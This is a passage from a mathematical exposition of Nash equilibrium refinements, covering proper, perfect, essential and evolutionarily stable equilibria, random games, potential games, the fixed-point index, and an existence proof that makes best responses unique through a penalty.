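Player 1 always does better with B than with Y, and player 2 always does better with R than with X. Yet (B,R) is now perfect. If player 2 plays L and X by mistake with probability δ each, T gives player 1 an expected payoff of δ − 2δ = −δ, while B gives 0. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

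Roger Myerson's answer, in 1978, was that players take more care to avoid costlier mistakes. He calls a completely mixed profile s ε-proper if, whenever action a pays player i less than action b against s,

sᵢ(a) ≤ ε × sᵢ(b).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Near (B,R), player 2 loses about 1 by playing X and almost nothing by playing L, so X can have at most ε times the probability of L. For ε below 1/2, T is then better than B for player 1, so B's probability must be at most ε times T's. This contradicts the assumption that player 1 nearly always plays B, so (B,R) is not proper.

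Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. Every strict equilibrium s* is proper, which can be shown using the map from Myerson's existence proof. This map sends a profile to the strategies that satisfy the ε-condition against it and give every action at least a small positive probability. In a small enough neighbourhood of s*, each player's equilibrium action is the only best response, so the ε-condition limits every other action to a probability of at most ε. For small ε the map therefore sends this neighbourhood into itself, and Kakutani's theorem gives an ε-proper profile there. These profiles converge to s* as ε goes to zero.

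A weak equilibrium can be proper and still look unreasonable. In another game from van Damme, player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2 or play a coordination game with player 2:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

(Out,R) is proper. If player 2 plays R, player 1 loses less by mistakenly playing B than T, so B is the more likely mistake, and R is the best reply to B. Forward induction leads instead to (T,L), the game's only strict equilibrium. B gives player 1 at most 1, so a player 1 who has turned down a sure 2 is presumably hoping for 3, and player 2 should expect T and choose L.

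### Strictly perfect and essential equilibria

Akira Okada's strictly perfect equilibrium strengthens perfect equilibrium by requiring robustness to every sequence of trembles instead of just one. Whatever minimum probabilities we impose on the actions, the restricted games must have equilibria that converge to the original equilibrium as the minimums go to zero. Every strict equilibrium s* meets this requirement. If every player gives their action in s* as much probability as the minimums allow, the resulting profile is an equilibrium of the restricted game when the minimums are small, and it converges to s* as they go to zero.

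Some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 2 plays L in every equilibrium, and player 1 may mix T and B in any proportion. Player 1 must put as much probability on T as the rules allow if player 2 makes the mistake C more often than R, and as much on B if R is more common. No single mixture of T and B is therefore close to what player 1 must play in both cases.

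Aliprantis and Topolyan (2009), in *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability*, prove that an equilibrium is strictly perfect if the best-response correspondence is continuous there, and that continuity at a profile means that the correspondence is constant nearby. Their example of a weak equilibrium that meets this condition has two identical rows, so it is strict up to equivalent strategies. In general, few other weak equilibria meet the condition, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the other players' probabilities, so two actions that tie at every nearby profile tie everywhere. The condition is not necessary for strict perfection. Okada showed that every completely mixed equilibrium is strictly perfect, including the one in matching pennies, where the best-response correspondence is discontinuous.

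Essential equilibria, which Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he introduced in 1962, are robust to small changes in payoffs rather than to mistakes. An equilibrium s is essential if for every r > 0 there is an η > 0 such that every game within distance η of the original has an equilibrium within distance r of s. Every strict equilibrium is essential, because it remains an equilibrium when payoffs change by less than half its payoff gap. (B,R) is not essential, because the game has no equilibrium near it when both players' payoffs at (B,R) are changed to −ε.

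Every essential equilibrium is strictly perfect, because small trembles change the expected payoff from each intended action only slightly and so amount to a small change in payoffs. The converse fails in Basu and Weibull's two-by-two game, where T and B tie against L and (T,L) is strictly perfect. If player 1's payoff at (B,L) rises slightly, player 1 plays B at every equilibrium, and if it falls slightly, player 1 always plays T. No mixture is close to both T and B, so the game has no essential equilibrium.

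Such games are exceptional. In almost all games, every equilibrium is regular, meaning that it moves smoothly when payoffs change, and every regular equilibrium is essential. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is regular, so it passes all the tests so far, and they give no reason to prefer (A,A) or (B,B) to it.

### Hyperstable sets

Some games have no robust equilibrium, so in 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Mertens looked for robust *sets* of equilibria. They also wanted which sets qualified not to depend on how a game is written down. Since a player can always mix, they count two games as equivalent if they differ only in that one table lists some mixtures, or duplicates, as extra actions. A hyperstable set is a closed set of equilibria such that, in every equivalent game, every small payoff change leaves an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set has this property.

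In the two-by-three game above, the whole segment of equilibria is hyperstable. If we add the even mixture of T and B as a third row and slightly raise player 1's payoff from it, that row becomes the only best response to L, so the hyperstable set has to contain the midpoint of the segment. The same construction works for any other mixture.

A strict equilibrium forms a hyperstable set by itself. In an equivalent game, the only new actions that do as well as a player's equilibrium action are copies of it. A small payoff change may affect which copies the players use, but every other action remains worse than these copies.

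Every finite game has a hyperstable set, but Kohlberg and Mertens rejected the concept because such a set can contain dominated strategies. In Basu and Weibull's game, a hyperstable set must contain (B,L), because (B,L) is the only equilibrium near the segment when player 1's payoff at (B,L) is slightly above 1 and player 2's payoff against B is slightly higher from L than from R.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

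In evolutionary biology, John Maynard Smith and George Price asked when a population whose members all behave in one way can resist a few mutants who behave differently. Individuals meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game, and u(x, y) is the payoff to strategy x against strategy y. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y,

1. u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x), and
2. if these are equal, u(x, y) > u(y, y).

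When mutants are rare, almost every opponent plays x, so the payoffs against x usually determine which strategy does better. If those payoffs are equal, the result depends on how each strategy does against the mutants.

If (x, x) is a strict equilibrium, the first inequality is always strict and the second condition never applies, so x is evolutionarily stable. If x is evolutionarily stable, then (x, x) is a Nash equilibrium, because that is exactly what the first condition requires. Neither converse holds.

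In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two Hawks fight, and the loser's payoff is −4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two Doves share the prize, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Let x play Hawk half the time. Against x, both Hawk and Dove earn 1/2, so (x, x) is weak. But if a mutant y plays Hawk with probability q,

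u(x, y) − u(y, y) = 2(q − 1/2)²,

which is positive whenever y differs from x. So x is evolutionarily stable without being strict. In the coordination game the corresponding difference for the mixed equilibrium is −3(q − 1/3)², so evolutionary stability rejects that equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only equilibrium strategy, x, assigns probability 1/3 to each action. Any mutant y earns 0 against x, and u(x, y) and u(y, y) are both 0, so the second condition fails and the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy. The weak equilibrium of game W is not evolutionarily stable either, if we identify T with L and B with R, because a mutant who plays T does as well as the rest of the population against B and better than they do against another mutant.

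Selten showed in 1980 that evolutionary stability coincides with strictness if the two animals always have different roles, such as owner and intruder. Suppose owners have another best response. A mutant who uses it as an owner, and behaves like everyone else as an intruder, earns the same as non-mutants against both mutants and non-mutants, so the second condition for evolutionary stability fails. With roles, the even mixture in Hawk-Dove is no longer stable, whereas "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder" is strict.

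### Strictness as a selection rule for networks

The model in Bala and Goyal's *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (2000) has a great many Nash equilibria but only one or two kinds of strict equilibrium. Each person decides whom to link to. The person who makes a link pays for it and gains access to the other person and to everyone that person can reach. In the simplest version, a player's payoff is the number of people reached minus c for each link made.

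*Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs* (2026) restates the main results. A Nash network is either empty or minimally connected, meaning that everyone reaches everyone else with no unnecessary links. A strict Nash network is either empty or a wheel, in which each person makes one link and the links form a single circle.

Suppose that, in a connected Nash network, Ann and Bob both link to Carol. Ann would do equally well by linking to Bob instead, since she would still reach Carol through him at the same cost, which makes the equilibrium weak. In a strict network, therefore, nobody receives more than one link. Everyone must make and receive at least one link for the network to be connected, so everyone makes and receives exactly one.

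When c is between 0 and 1, the empty network is not an equilibrium, because a link to anyone is worth its cost. For three and four people we can list all the Nash networks by hand:

| Form of the network | Three people | Four people | Strict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel | 2 | 6 | yes |
| A tree with links in both directions | 3 | 16 | no |
| A wheel of three, with a fourth person linked both ways to one member | – | 24 | no |
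| Two wheels of three that share a link | – | 12 | no |
| **All Nash networks** | **5** | **58** | |

Strictness determines the shape of the network but not who links to whom, since n people can form (n − 1)! different wheels. If c is between 1 and n − 1, the empty network is also strict, and if c is above n − 1, it is the only equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper by Bala and Goyal reaches the same two shapes through a process in which people revise their links over time.

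### An objection to all refinements

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, argue against any refinement of Nash equilibrium. They impose three axioms on rules that accept some strategy profiles in each game.

- **Consequentialism.** Two actions are clones if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. A player may divide probability between clones in any way, and deleting a clone changes nothing else.
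- **Consistency.** A profile that the rule accepts in two games with the same actions is also acceptable in any weighted average of them. One can think of players who choose before a coin toss decides which game they are in.
- **Rationality.** If one action beats all of a player's other actions whatever the others do, the player gives it positive probability.

Nash equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms and totality, which requires a rule to accept at least one profile in every game. Brandl and Brandt first show that a rule satisfying the three axioms can accept only Nash equilibria. They then show that any game with an equilibrium s is an average of games in which s is the only equilibrium, apart from clones. A total rule that satisfies the axioms must accept s in each of those games, so by consistency it must accept s in the original. This argument applies even to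 (B,R) in game W.

Strictness satisfies rationality, as every refinement does. It also satisfies consistency, because a deviation that causes a loss in both games causes a loss in their average. It violates totality, because matching pennies has no strict equilibrium. Under the literal definition it also violates consequentialism, because adding a clone of A to the coordination game makes (A,A) a weak equilibrium. If best responses need only be unique up to equivalent strategies, strictness satisfies consequentialism and violates only totality.

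Accepting the strict equilibria where there are any, and all Nash equilibria elsewhere, would restore totality but violate consistency. If we multiply player 1's payoffs in the coordination game by 3 and player 2's by −1, player 2 wants to mismatch, so the only equilibrium is the mixed one, in which both players choose A with probability 1/3. Swapping the two multipliers gives a game with the same unique equilibrium. The rule accepts this mixed equilibrium in both games, but their average is the original coordination game, where the rule accepts only (A,A) and (B,B).

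A defender of refinements can argue that consistency is too strong a requirement here. The average of the two games has a strict equilibrium that neither game has on its own, so the players have a new option. Van Damme cites John Harsanyi and Selten, who thought it more natural to choose a strict equilibrium when one exists, and otherwise to look for a principle that avoids the most unstable weak equilibria.

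Perfect equilibrium also violates consistency, but this violation is easier to defend. In Brandl and Brandt's example, an action of player 1 is sensible in one game if player 2's mistakes mostly go one way, and in another game if they mostly go the other way. No single belief about mistakes supports the action in both games. Another action weakly dominates it in the average of the two games, but consistency would require a rule to accept it there.

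Brandl and Brandt also prove that any rule nearly satisfying the axioms accepts only approximate equilibria. The result does not require such a rule to accept every equilibrium, so it allows refinements.

| Concept | Does every finite game have one? | Relation to strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equilibrium | No | – |
| Quasi-strict equilibrium | Yes with two players, not with more | The pure ones are exactly the strict equilibria |
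| Perfect equilibrium | Yes | Includes every strict equilibrium |
| Proper equilibrium | Yes | Includes every strict equilibrium |
| Strictly perfect equilibrium | No | Includes every strict equilibrium |
| Essential equilibrium | No, but almost all games do | Includes every strict equilibrium |
| Hyperstable set | Yes | Each strict equilibrium forms one by itself |
| Evolutionarily stable strategy (symmetric games) | No | Includes every symmetric strict equilibrium; equivalent to strictness if players have distinct roles |

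## How strict equilibria imply that mixed equilibria exist

Some games have no strict equilibrium, which is the main objection to strictness as a refinement. Games with several strict equilibria must also have equilibria that are not strict. The proof assigns each equilibrium an integer, called its index, and uses the fact that the indices in any finite game add up to +1.

### Strict equilibria in random games

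Fill the payoff table of an m×n game with independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, so every pure equilibrium is strict. A cell is an equilibrium if player 1's payoff is the highest of the m in its column and player 2's is the highest of the n in its row. These events are independent and have probabilities 1/m and 1/n, so each cell is an equilibrium with probability 1/(mn). There are mn cells, so the average number of strict equilibria is 1 for a table of any size.

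In a two-by-two game, each player has one best response to each of the other's actions. That makes four best responses with two possibilities each, or 16 equally likely patterns. In two patterns the best responses form a cycle, as in matching pennies, and there is no strict equilibrium. In two others the players either both want to match or both want to mismatch, and there are two strict equilibria. The other 12 patterns have one each. The probabilities of none, one and two strict equilibria are therefore 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8.

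For larger tables, note that two strict equilibria cannot share a row or a column, since a player has only one best response to each action. The average number of ways to pick t cells that are all equilibria is therefore

S_t = C(m,t) × C(n,t) × t! / (mn)^t,

where C(m,t) is the number of ways to choose t rows out of m. The probability of at least one strict equilibrium is S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − …, which for a two-by-two game gives 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. As both m and n grow, S_t approaches 1/t!, and the sum approaches

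1 − 1/2! + 1/3! − … = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

*Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games* (Dresher, 1968) is an early version of the 1970 article that van Damme cites. In it, Dresher credits the two-player formula to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman and extends the limit to any number of players. Dresher hoped that mixed strategies would rarely be necessary, because decision-makers dislike leaving a choice to chance.

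*A Note on the Probability of k Pure Nash Equilibria* (Stanford, 1995) derives the probability that a game has exactly k pure equilibria. In large games, this probability approaches 1/(e × k!), the Poisson distribution with mean 1.

| Number of strict equilibria | 2×2 | 3×3 | Very large games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 75% | 58.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 19.8% | 18.4% |
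| 3 or more | – | 0.8% | 8.0% |

The same limit holds when the number of players grows instead of the number of actions. In that case, *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) shows that for any ε > 0, the probability tends to 1 that some pure profile leaves no player able to gain more than ε by deviating.

These figures assume that the players' payoffs are unrelated. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, collect the corresponding results for other types of n×n game:

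| Type of game | Average number of strict equilibria | Average for n = 10 | Chance of at least one as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 | 78% |
| Zero-sum | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | 0.0001 | tends to 0 |
| Common payoffs | n²/(2n − 1) | 5.3 | 100% |

In a zero-sum game, player 1's payoff at an equilibrium must be the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, which is rare in a big table. If both players always get the same payoff, a cell is an equilibrium when its payoff is the highest of the 2n − 1 numbers in its row and column, which has probability 1/(2n − 1). In a symmetric game, a diagonal cell needs to meet only one condition instead of two, because both players face the same situation there. The n diagonal cells together contribute 1 to the average number of equilibria, and the other cells together contribute 1 − 1/n.

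When ties are possible, pure and strict equilibria must be counted separately. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) considers N players with two actions each. Let α be the probability that a player's two actions tie. At a given profile, a player's action is strictly better than the alternative with probability (1 − α)/2 and at least as good with probability (1 + α)/2. Since there are 2^N profiles, the average number of equilibria is (1 − α)^N for strict equilibria and (1 + α)^N for all pure equilibria. Ties therefore make strict equilibria rarer and weak pure equilibria more common. With 20 players and α = 0.1, there are on average about 0.12 strict equilibria and 6.7 pure equilibria.

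### Potential games

The common-payoff games in the table are potential games, which always have a strict equilibrium if there are no ties. A finite game is a potential game if it has an ordinal potential. This is a function P that assigns a number to each pure profile, such that whenever one player switches actions, that player's payoff rises exactly when P rises.

As van Damme notes, a profile that maximises P is a pure equilibrium, because any player who gained by switching would raise P further. If no player is ever indifferent between two actions against the same actions of the others, every switch makes the player who switches worse off, so the equilibrium is strict. The players can also reach a strict equilibrium without knowing P, by taking turns making improvements. P rises at every step and there are finitely many profiles, so the process must stop.

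In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of suspects who inform is a potential, because informing always raises a suspect's own payoff. This number is highest at (Inform, Inform), so maximising a potential need not be good for the players. Matching pennies has no potential, because the players' improvements form a cycle and P would have to rise at every step around it.

When all players have the same payoffs, that shared payoff is itself a potential. Roberts observes in *Pure Nash Equilibria of Coordination Matrix Games* that the largest entry in the payoff table is always an equilibrium if the entries are all different. Roberts also gives the exact distribution of the number of pure equilibria. A random three-by-three table has one with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.6 and three with probability 0.1.

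The 1 − 1/e limit implies that many large games have no ordinal potential. Small games often have one. A two-by-two game without ties has one unless its best responses run in a circle, which happens in only two patterns. A stricter notion, the exact potential, requires P to change by exactly as much as the payoff of the player who switches. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) points out that games with an exact potential have measure zero among all games. A theorem about almost all games, such as Harsanyi's, might therefore fail for all of them, so one has to check separately whether it applies.

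### The index of an equilibrium

The index is easiest to see for a continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Its fixed points are the places where its graph meets the diagonal. Suppose the graph crosses the diagonal at each fixed point rather than just touching it. A fixed point has index +1 if the graph crosses from above to below as x increases, and −1 if it crosses from below to above. The crossings alternate in direction, and the first and last both have index +1 because the graph cannot start below the diagonal or end above it. The indices therefore add up to +1.

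In more than one dimension, let d(x) = x − f(x). If the derivative of d at a fixed point is an invertible matrix, the index is the sign of its determinant. In two dimensions, a geometric definition also works for every isolated fixed point. The index is the net number of anticlockwise turns that the vector d(x) makes as x travels once anticlockwise around a small circle about the fixed point. Higher dimensions have an analogous definition. For a fixed point on the boundary, one first extends f to points outside the set.

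For games, f can be the map T from Nash's second proof. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, notes that the indices are the same for other continuous maps whose fixed points are the equilibria and that vary continuously with the payoffs, so the index depends only on the game.

At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the arrows turn the opposite way from x, so the index is −1. To see this, plot player 1's probability of A from left to right and player 2's from bottom to top. To the right of the equilibrium, player 1 plays A more often than in equilibrium, so T moves player 2 towards A, which is up. Above the equilibrium, T moves player 1 towards A, which is to the right. So as x goes anticlockwise from right to top, the movement turns clockwise from up to right. (The arrow d points the opposite way from the movement, but this does not affect the number of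 turns.) In matching pennies, player 2 moves towards tails when player 1 shows heads too often, so the movement to the right of the equilibrium is down. Above the equilibrium it is still to the right, so the arrows turn anticlockwise and the index is +1.

A finite game may have infinitely many equilibria, but they form finitely many connected sets, called components. Each component has an index, and an isolated equilibrium is a component by itself.

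McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, sets out the axioms that determine the index. Three of them are enough to derive the sum:

1. A constant map has index +1 at its fixed point.
2. The index of a region is the sum of the indices of the separate components inside it.
3. A gradual change in the map does not alter the index of a region as long as no fixed point crosses the region's boundary.

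For any profile c, the map (1 − t)f(x) + tc changes continuously from f to the constant map c as t rises from 0 to 1. The set S of mixed profiles is convex, so every intermediate map also sends S into itself, and no fixed point can leave S. The total index therefore does not change. It is +1 for the constant map, so the indices of a game's components always add up to +1. This implies Nash's theorem, because a game without equilibria would have a total of 0.

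The axioms also apply to set-valued maps such as the best-response correspondence. This correspondence is constant near a strict equilibrium, so every strict equilibrium has index +1 by the first axiom.

### From strict equilibria to further equilibria

Suppose that a game has k strict equilibria. They contribute k to the total, so the indices of the other components add up to

1 − k.

If k is at least 2, this number is negative, so the game has at least one more equilibrium, and that equilibrium is weak. The argument holds even if the game has ties or infinitely many equilibria. In a game without ties, every pure equilibrium is strict, so the additional equilibrium must be mixed.

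If a game has ties, a component of nonzero index may contain no mixed equilibrium. For example, the only equilibrium of Solan's three-player game, (Top, Left, West), is pure and weak. Its index is +1 because the indices of a game's equilibrium components sum to +1 and this game has only one component.

The sum gives more information about generic games, where every equilibrium is regular and so has index +1 or −1. If b equilibria have index −1, then b + 1 have index +1, and the total number is 2b + 1. A generic game therefore has an odd number of equilibria, which is the result that gave Harsanyi's 1973 paper its title. The k strict equilibria are among the b + 1 with index +1, so b is at least k − 1. If k is at least 1, the game therefore has at least

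2k − 1

equilibria, of which at least k − 1 are mixed.

Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *A Bound on the Proportion of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Generic Games*, state the result in terms of the total number of equilibria. If a generic game has 2α + 1 equilibria, at least α of them are mixed, or equivalently, at most α + 1 are pure. The mixed equilibria include all those with index −1, because every pure equilibrium of a generic game is strict and so has index +1.

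The coordination game has exactly the minimum number. Its two strict equilibria have index +1 each and its mixed equilibrium has index −1. In three-by-three pure coordination, both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. At any equilibrium they use the same set of actions, each with equal probability:

| Actions in the support | Number of equilibria | Index of each | Contribution |
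|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Two | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| All three | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **7** | | **+1** |

The index of an equilibrium does not change if we delete actions that are not best responses there. At an equilibrium with two actions in the support, the third action has a lower payoff, so deleting it leaves a two-by-two coordination game, in which the equilibrium has index −1. The index of the last equilibrium then follows from the sum of the indices.

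The bound for three strict equilibria is five, two fewer than this game has. The following game has exactly five:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

B always pays 2, while A and C each pay 3 if the other player chooses the same action and 0 otherwise. The three cells on the diagonal are strict equilibria. There is a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and another with C in place of A. No equilibrium mixes A and C, because each does at least as well as B only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 2/3, and these probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

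The bound can also be far below the actual number of equilibria. In a 100×100 game where both players receive the same random payoffs, the average number of strict equilibria is about 50, so the bound guarantees only about 100 equilibria on average. Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, calculates an average of about 2.66 × 10¹⁶ equilibria when the payoffs come from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails.

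McLennan (1997), in *The maximal generic number of pure Nash equilibria*, shows that the maximum value of k in generic games is the number of pure profiles divided by the largest number of actions available to any player. For three players with two actions each, this maximum is 8/2 = 4, and a generic game that reaches it must also have at least three mixed equilibria.

A game with four strict equilibria shows how the sum works when the other equilibria are not isolated. Three people each decide whether to raise a hand. Everyone gets 1 if the number of raised hands is even and 0 if it is odd. The four profiles with no hands or two hands up are strict equilibria, because anyone who switches alone makes the number odd. In the remaining equilibria, at least two people raise a hand with probability 1/2, and the third can do so with any probability. Whatever one person does, at least one of the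 others raises a hand with probability 1/2, so the number is even with probability 1/2.

These equilibria form three line segments that cross where all three people toss a coin. The segments make up one component, with index 1 − 4 = −3. A small payoff change that makes the game generic splits the component into isolated equilibria whose indices still add up to −3, so at least three mixed equilibria remain near it.

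### When the index is zero

In game W, (T,L) is strict and has index +1. The only other equilibrium is (B,R), so its index must be 0. As noted earlier, (B,R) disappears if both players get −ε there instead of 0. If they get +ε instead, (B,R) becomes strict and a new equilibrium appears near it, in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L with probability

ε/(1 + ε).

The strict equilibrium has index +1 and the mixed one has index −1, so the total index near (B,R) is still 0. Small payoff changes can therefore remove an equilibrium of index 0 or split it into a pair, but they cannot replace it with a single regular equilibrium.

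The index also explains how small payoff changes affect the three-by-three game from Hansen and Nie, which has two lines of equilibria. Adding 0.01 to player 1's payoffs from B leaves one equilibrium near the second line and none near the first, so the first line has index 0 and the second has index +1. Subtracting 0.01 instead gives two equilibria near the first line, with indices +1 and −1, and one near the second. Every equilibrium on the first line except its endpoints is quasi-strict, so an equilibrium in which players use all their best responses can still disappear after a small payoff change.

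### What the index says about robustness

If a component has a nonzero index, every game with close enough payoffs has an equilibrium near it. The third axiom implies this, because a small payoff change cannot make the total index near the component 0. In Basu and Weibull's two-by-two game, the segment of equilibria on which player 2 plays L is the only component, so it has index +1 and every game with close enough payoffs has an equilibrium near the segment. But, as we have seen, no single equilibrium on the segment is essential.

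An isolated equilibrium with a nonzero index is essential, but its probabilities may still shift when payoffs change, as they do for the mixed equilibrium in the coordination game.

McLennan reports a theorem by Demichelis and Ritzberger about processes in which players gradually adjust their strategies, never in a direction that lowers their own expected payoff, and stop only at Nash equilibria. If an isolated equilibrium is stable under at least one such process, its index is +1. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game has index −1, so it is not stable under any of these processes. McLennan proposes as a general principle that people will not repeatedly play isolated equilibria with index −1, but stresses that this is a hypothesis about behaviour and may have exceptions.

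An index of +1 does not guarantee stability under a given process. In three-by-three coordination, the equal mixture of all three actions has index +1. But if both players choose A slightly more often than the other two actions, A becomes the best action and Nash's map T moves them further towards it.

Pahl notes that a component of index 0 can survive every small payoff change, so the index does not always detect robustness. Pahl finds that it does for isolated, completely mixed equilibria where the matrix of derivatives of the indifference equations has full rank or one less. Such an equilibrium has index +1, −1 or 0, and it is essential exactly when its index is not 0.

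Pahl's main example is a three-player game by Eilon Solan and O. N. Solan in which each player chooses a or b. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of a exceed 1/2. The payoff from a minus the payoff from b is

- player 1: 4(p₂ − p₃ + p₂p₃),
- player 2: 4(p₃ − p₁ + p₃p₁),
- player 3: 4(p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂).

All three are zero when everyone chooses a with probability 1/2. To see what happens nearby, set the second and third expressions to zero and solve for p₃ and p₂. Player 1's advantage from a becomes

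12p₁²/(1 − p₁²).

This advantage touches zero at p₁ = 0 without crossing it, so the index is 0. If player 1 gets slightly more from a, whatever the others do, the advantage is positive for every small p₁ and the equilibrium disappears. If player 1 gets 0.03 less from a, there are two equilibria, with p₁ at about 0.05 and −0.05. The original equilibrium behaves like (B,R) in game W, although it is completely mixed and therefore quasi-strict.

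Outside this class, the index can be any integer. Pahl proves that each integer occurs as the index of an isolated completely mixed equilibrium of some three-player game. The proof starts from a function that has the required index at zero. For positive m, when a complex number z travels once around zero, z^m travels around it m times, so z^m has index m there. Replacing z by its mirror image in the real axis gives −m, and the map (x, y) → (x², y) gives 0. A construction by Ruchira Datta then produces a three-player game whose indifference equations reduce to the chosen function, and Pahl shows that the reduction preserves the index.

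With two players, an isolated completely mixed equilibrium must have index +1 or −1, because each player's indifference equations are linear in the other's probabilities and the equilibrium can be isolated only if the matrix of these equations is invertible. For more players, Pahl leaves open whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index 0 and still survive every small payoff change, but expects that such an example exists.

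## Proving existence by first making best responses unique

Adding up indices reveals further equilibria only in games that already have at least two strict ones. Another method proves that an equilibrium exists in every finite game, including games such as matching pennies that have no strict equilibrium. It alters the payoffs slightly so that each player always has exactly one best response, which makes any equilibrium of the altered game strict. As the alteration shrinks to zero, these strict equilibria have a limit point, which is an equilibrium of the original game but may be weak.

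### A penalty on concentrated strategies

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, use this method for games with a continuum of actions. It takes a simple form in finite games. For a mixed strategy sᵢ, let ‖sᵢ‖² be the sum of the squares of its probabilities. This sum is 1 for a pure strategy and 1/m for an equal mixture of m actions. Choose a small ε > 0 and change player i's payoff to

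uᵢ(s) − ε‖sᵢ‖².

The penalty is highest for pure strategies, as if it took effort to stick to a single action.

1. **The best response is unique.** Let vᵢ again be the list of payoffs that i's actions earn against the others' strategies, so that i's expected payoff is vᵢ · sᵢ. Completing the square gives

   vᵢ · sᵢ − ε‖sᵢ‖² = ‖vᵢ‖²/(4ε) − ε‖sᵢ − vᵢ/(2ε)‖².

Player i cannot affect the first term on the right, so i's best response is the mixed strategy closest to vᵢ/(2ε). The set of mixed strategies is closed and convex, so it has exactly one point closest to any given point.

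2. **An equilibrium exists.** The closest point moves continuously when the given point moves, and vᵢ varies continuously with the others' strategies. The best response is therefore a continuous function from S to itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point s(ε).

3. **The equilibrium is strict.** At the closest point of a convex set, the lines to the given point and to any other point of the set form an angle of at least 90 degrees. It follows that a player who switches from sᵢ(ε) to tᵢ loses at least

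   ε‖tᵢ − sᵢ(ε)‖².

4. **The penalty vanishes.** Let ε run through a sequence that falls to 0. Since S is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the equilibria s(ε) converges to a profile s*. In terms of the original payoffs, step 3 means that

   uᵢ(s(ε)) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ε)) ≥ ε‖sᵢ(ε)‖² − ε‖tᵢ‖² + ε‖tᵢ − sᵢ(ε)‖².

In the limit, the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is uᵢ(s*) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ). No deviation from s* is profitable, so s* is a Nash equilibrium.

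Strictness can disappear only in step 4. The loss that step 3 guarantees is proportional to ε, so it goes to zero in the limit.

### Three games with the penalty

Suppose that player 2 in matching pennies shows heads half the time. If player 1 shows heads with probability p, the coins bring in 0 on average, and the penalty leaves player 1 with

−ε(p² + (1 − p)²) = −ε/2 − 2ε(p − 1/2)².

Player 1's only best response is p = 1/2, and deviating to any other p lowers the payoff by 2ε(p − 1/2)². With ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.05 from showing heads for certain and 0.002 from showing it with probability 0.6. The same holds for player 2, so the even mixture is a strict equilibrium of the changed game. This equilibrium is the same for every ε, but the loss from deviating goes to zero as ε does.

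In the changed game, a strict equilibrium can be mixed because payoffs are no longer linear in a player's own probabilities. Heads and tails each give player 1 −ε here, but the even mixture gives −ε/2, so player 1 strictly prefers it to either pure strategy.

In the coordination game, the best response to a player who chooses A with probability q is to choose A with probability

1/2 + (3q − 1)/(4ε),

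or with probability 0 or 1 if this number falls outside the range from 0 to 1. For ε below 1/2 the changed game has three equilibria, all strict. Two of them are (A,A) and (B,B). In the third, both players choose A with probability (1 − 2ε)/(3 − 4ε), which is 0.308 for ε = 0.1 and 0.331 for ε = 0.01, and tends to 1/3.

(A,A) and (B,B) remain strict in the limit because their strictness does not depend on the penalty. At a strict equilibrium with payoff gap Δ, a player who moves probability r to other actions loses at least Δr in payoff and reduces the penalty by at most 2εr. The strategy profile therefore remains an equilibrium under every penalty with ε < Δ/2.

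The method does not find every equilibrium. In game W, if player 2 chooses L with probability q, player 1's best response in the changed game is to choose T with probability 1/2 + q/(4ε), capped at 1. This probability is never below 1/2, so the changed game has no equilibrium near (B,R). For ε up to 1/4, its only equilibrium is (T,L). A penalty chosen to grow with the distance from B and R would make (B,R) a strict equilibrium of the changed game.

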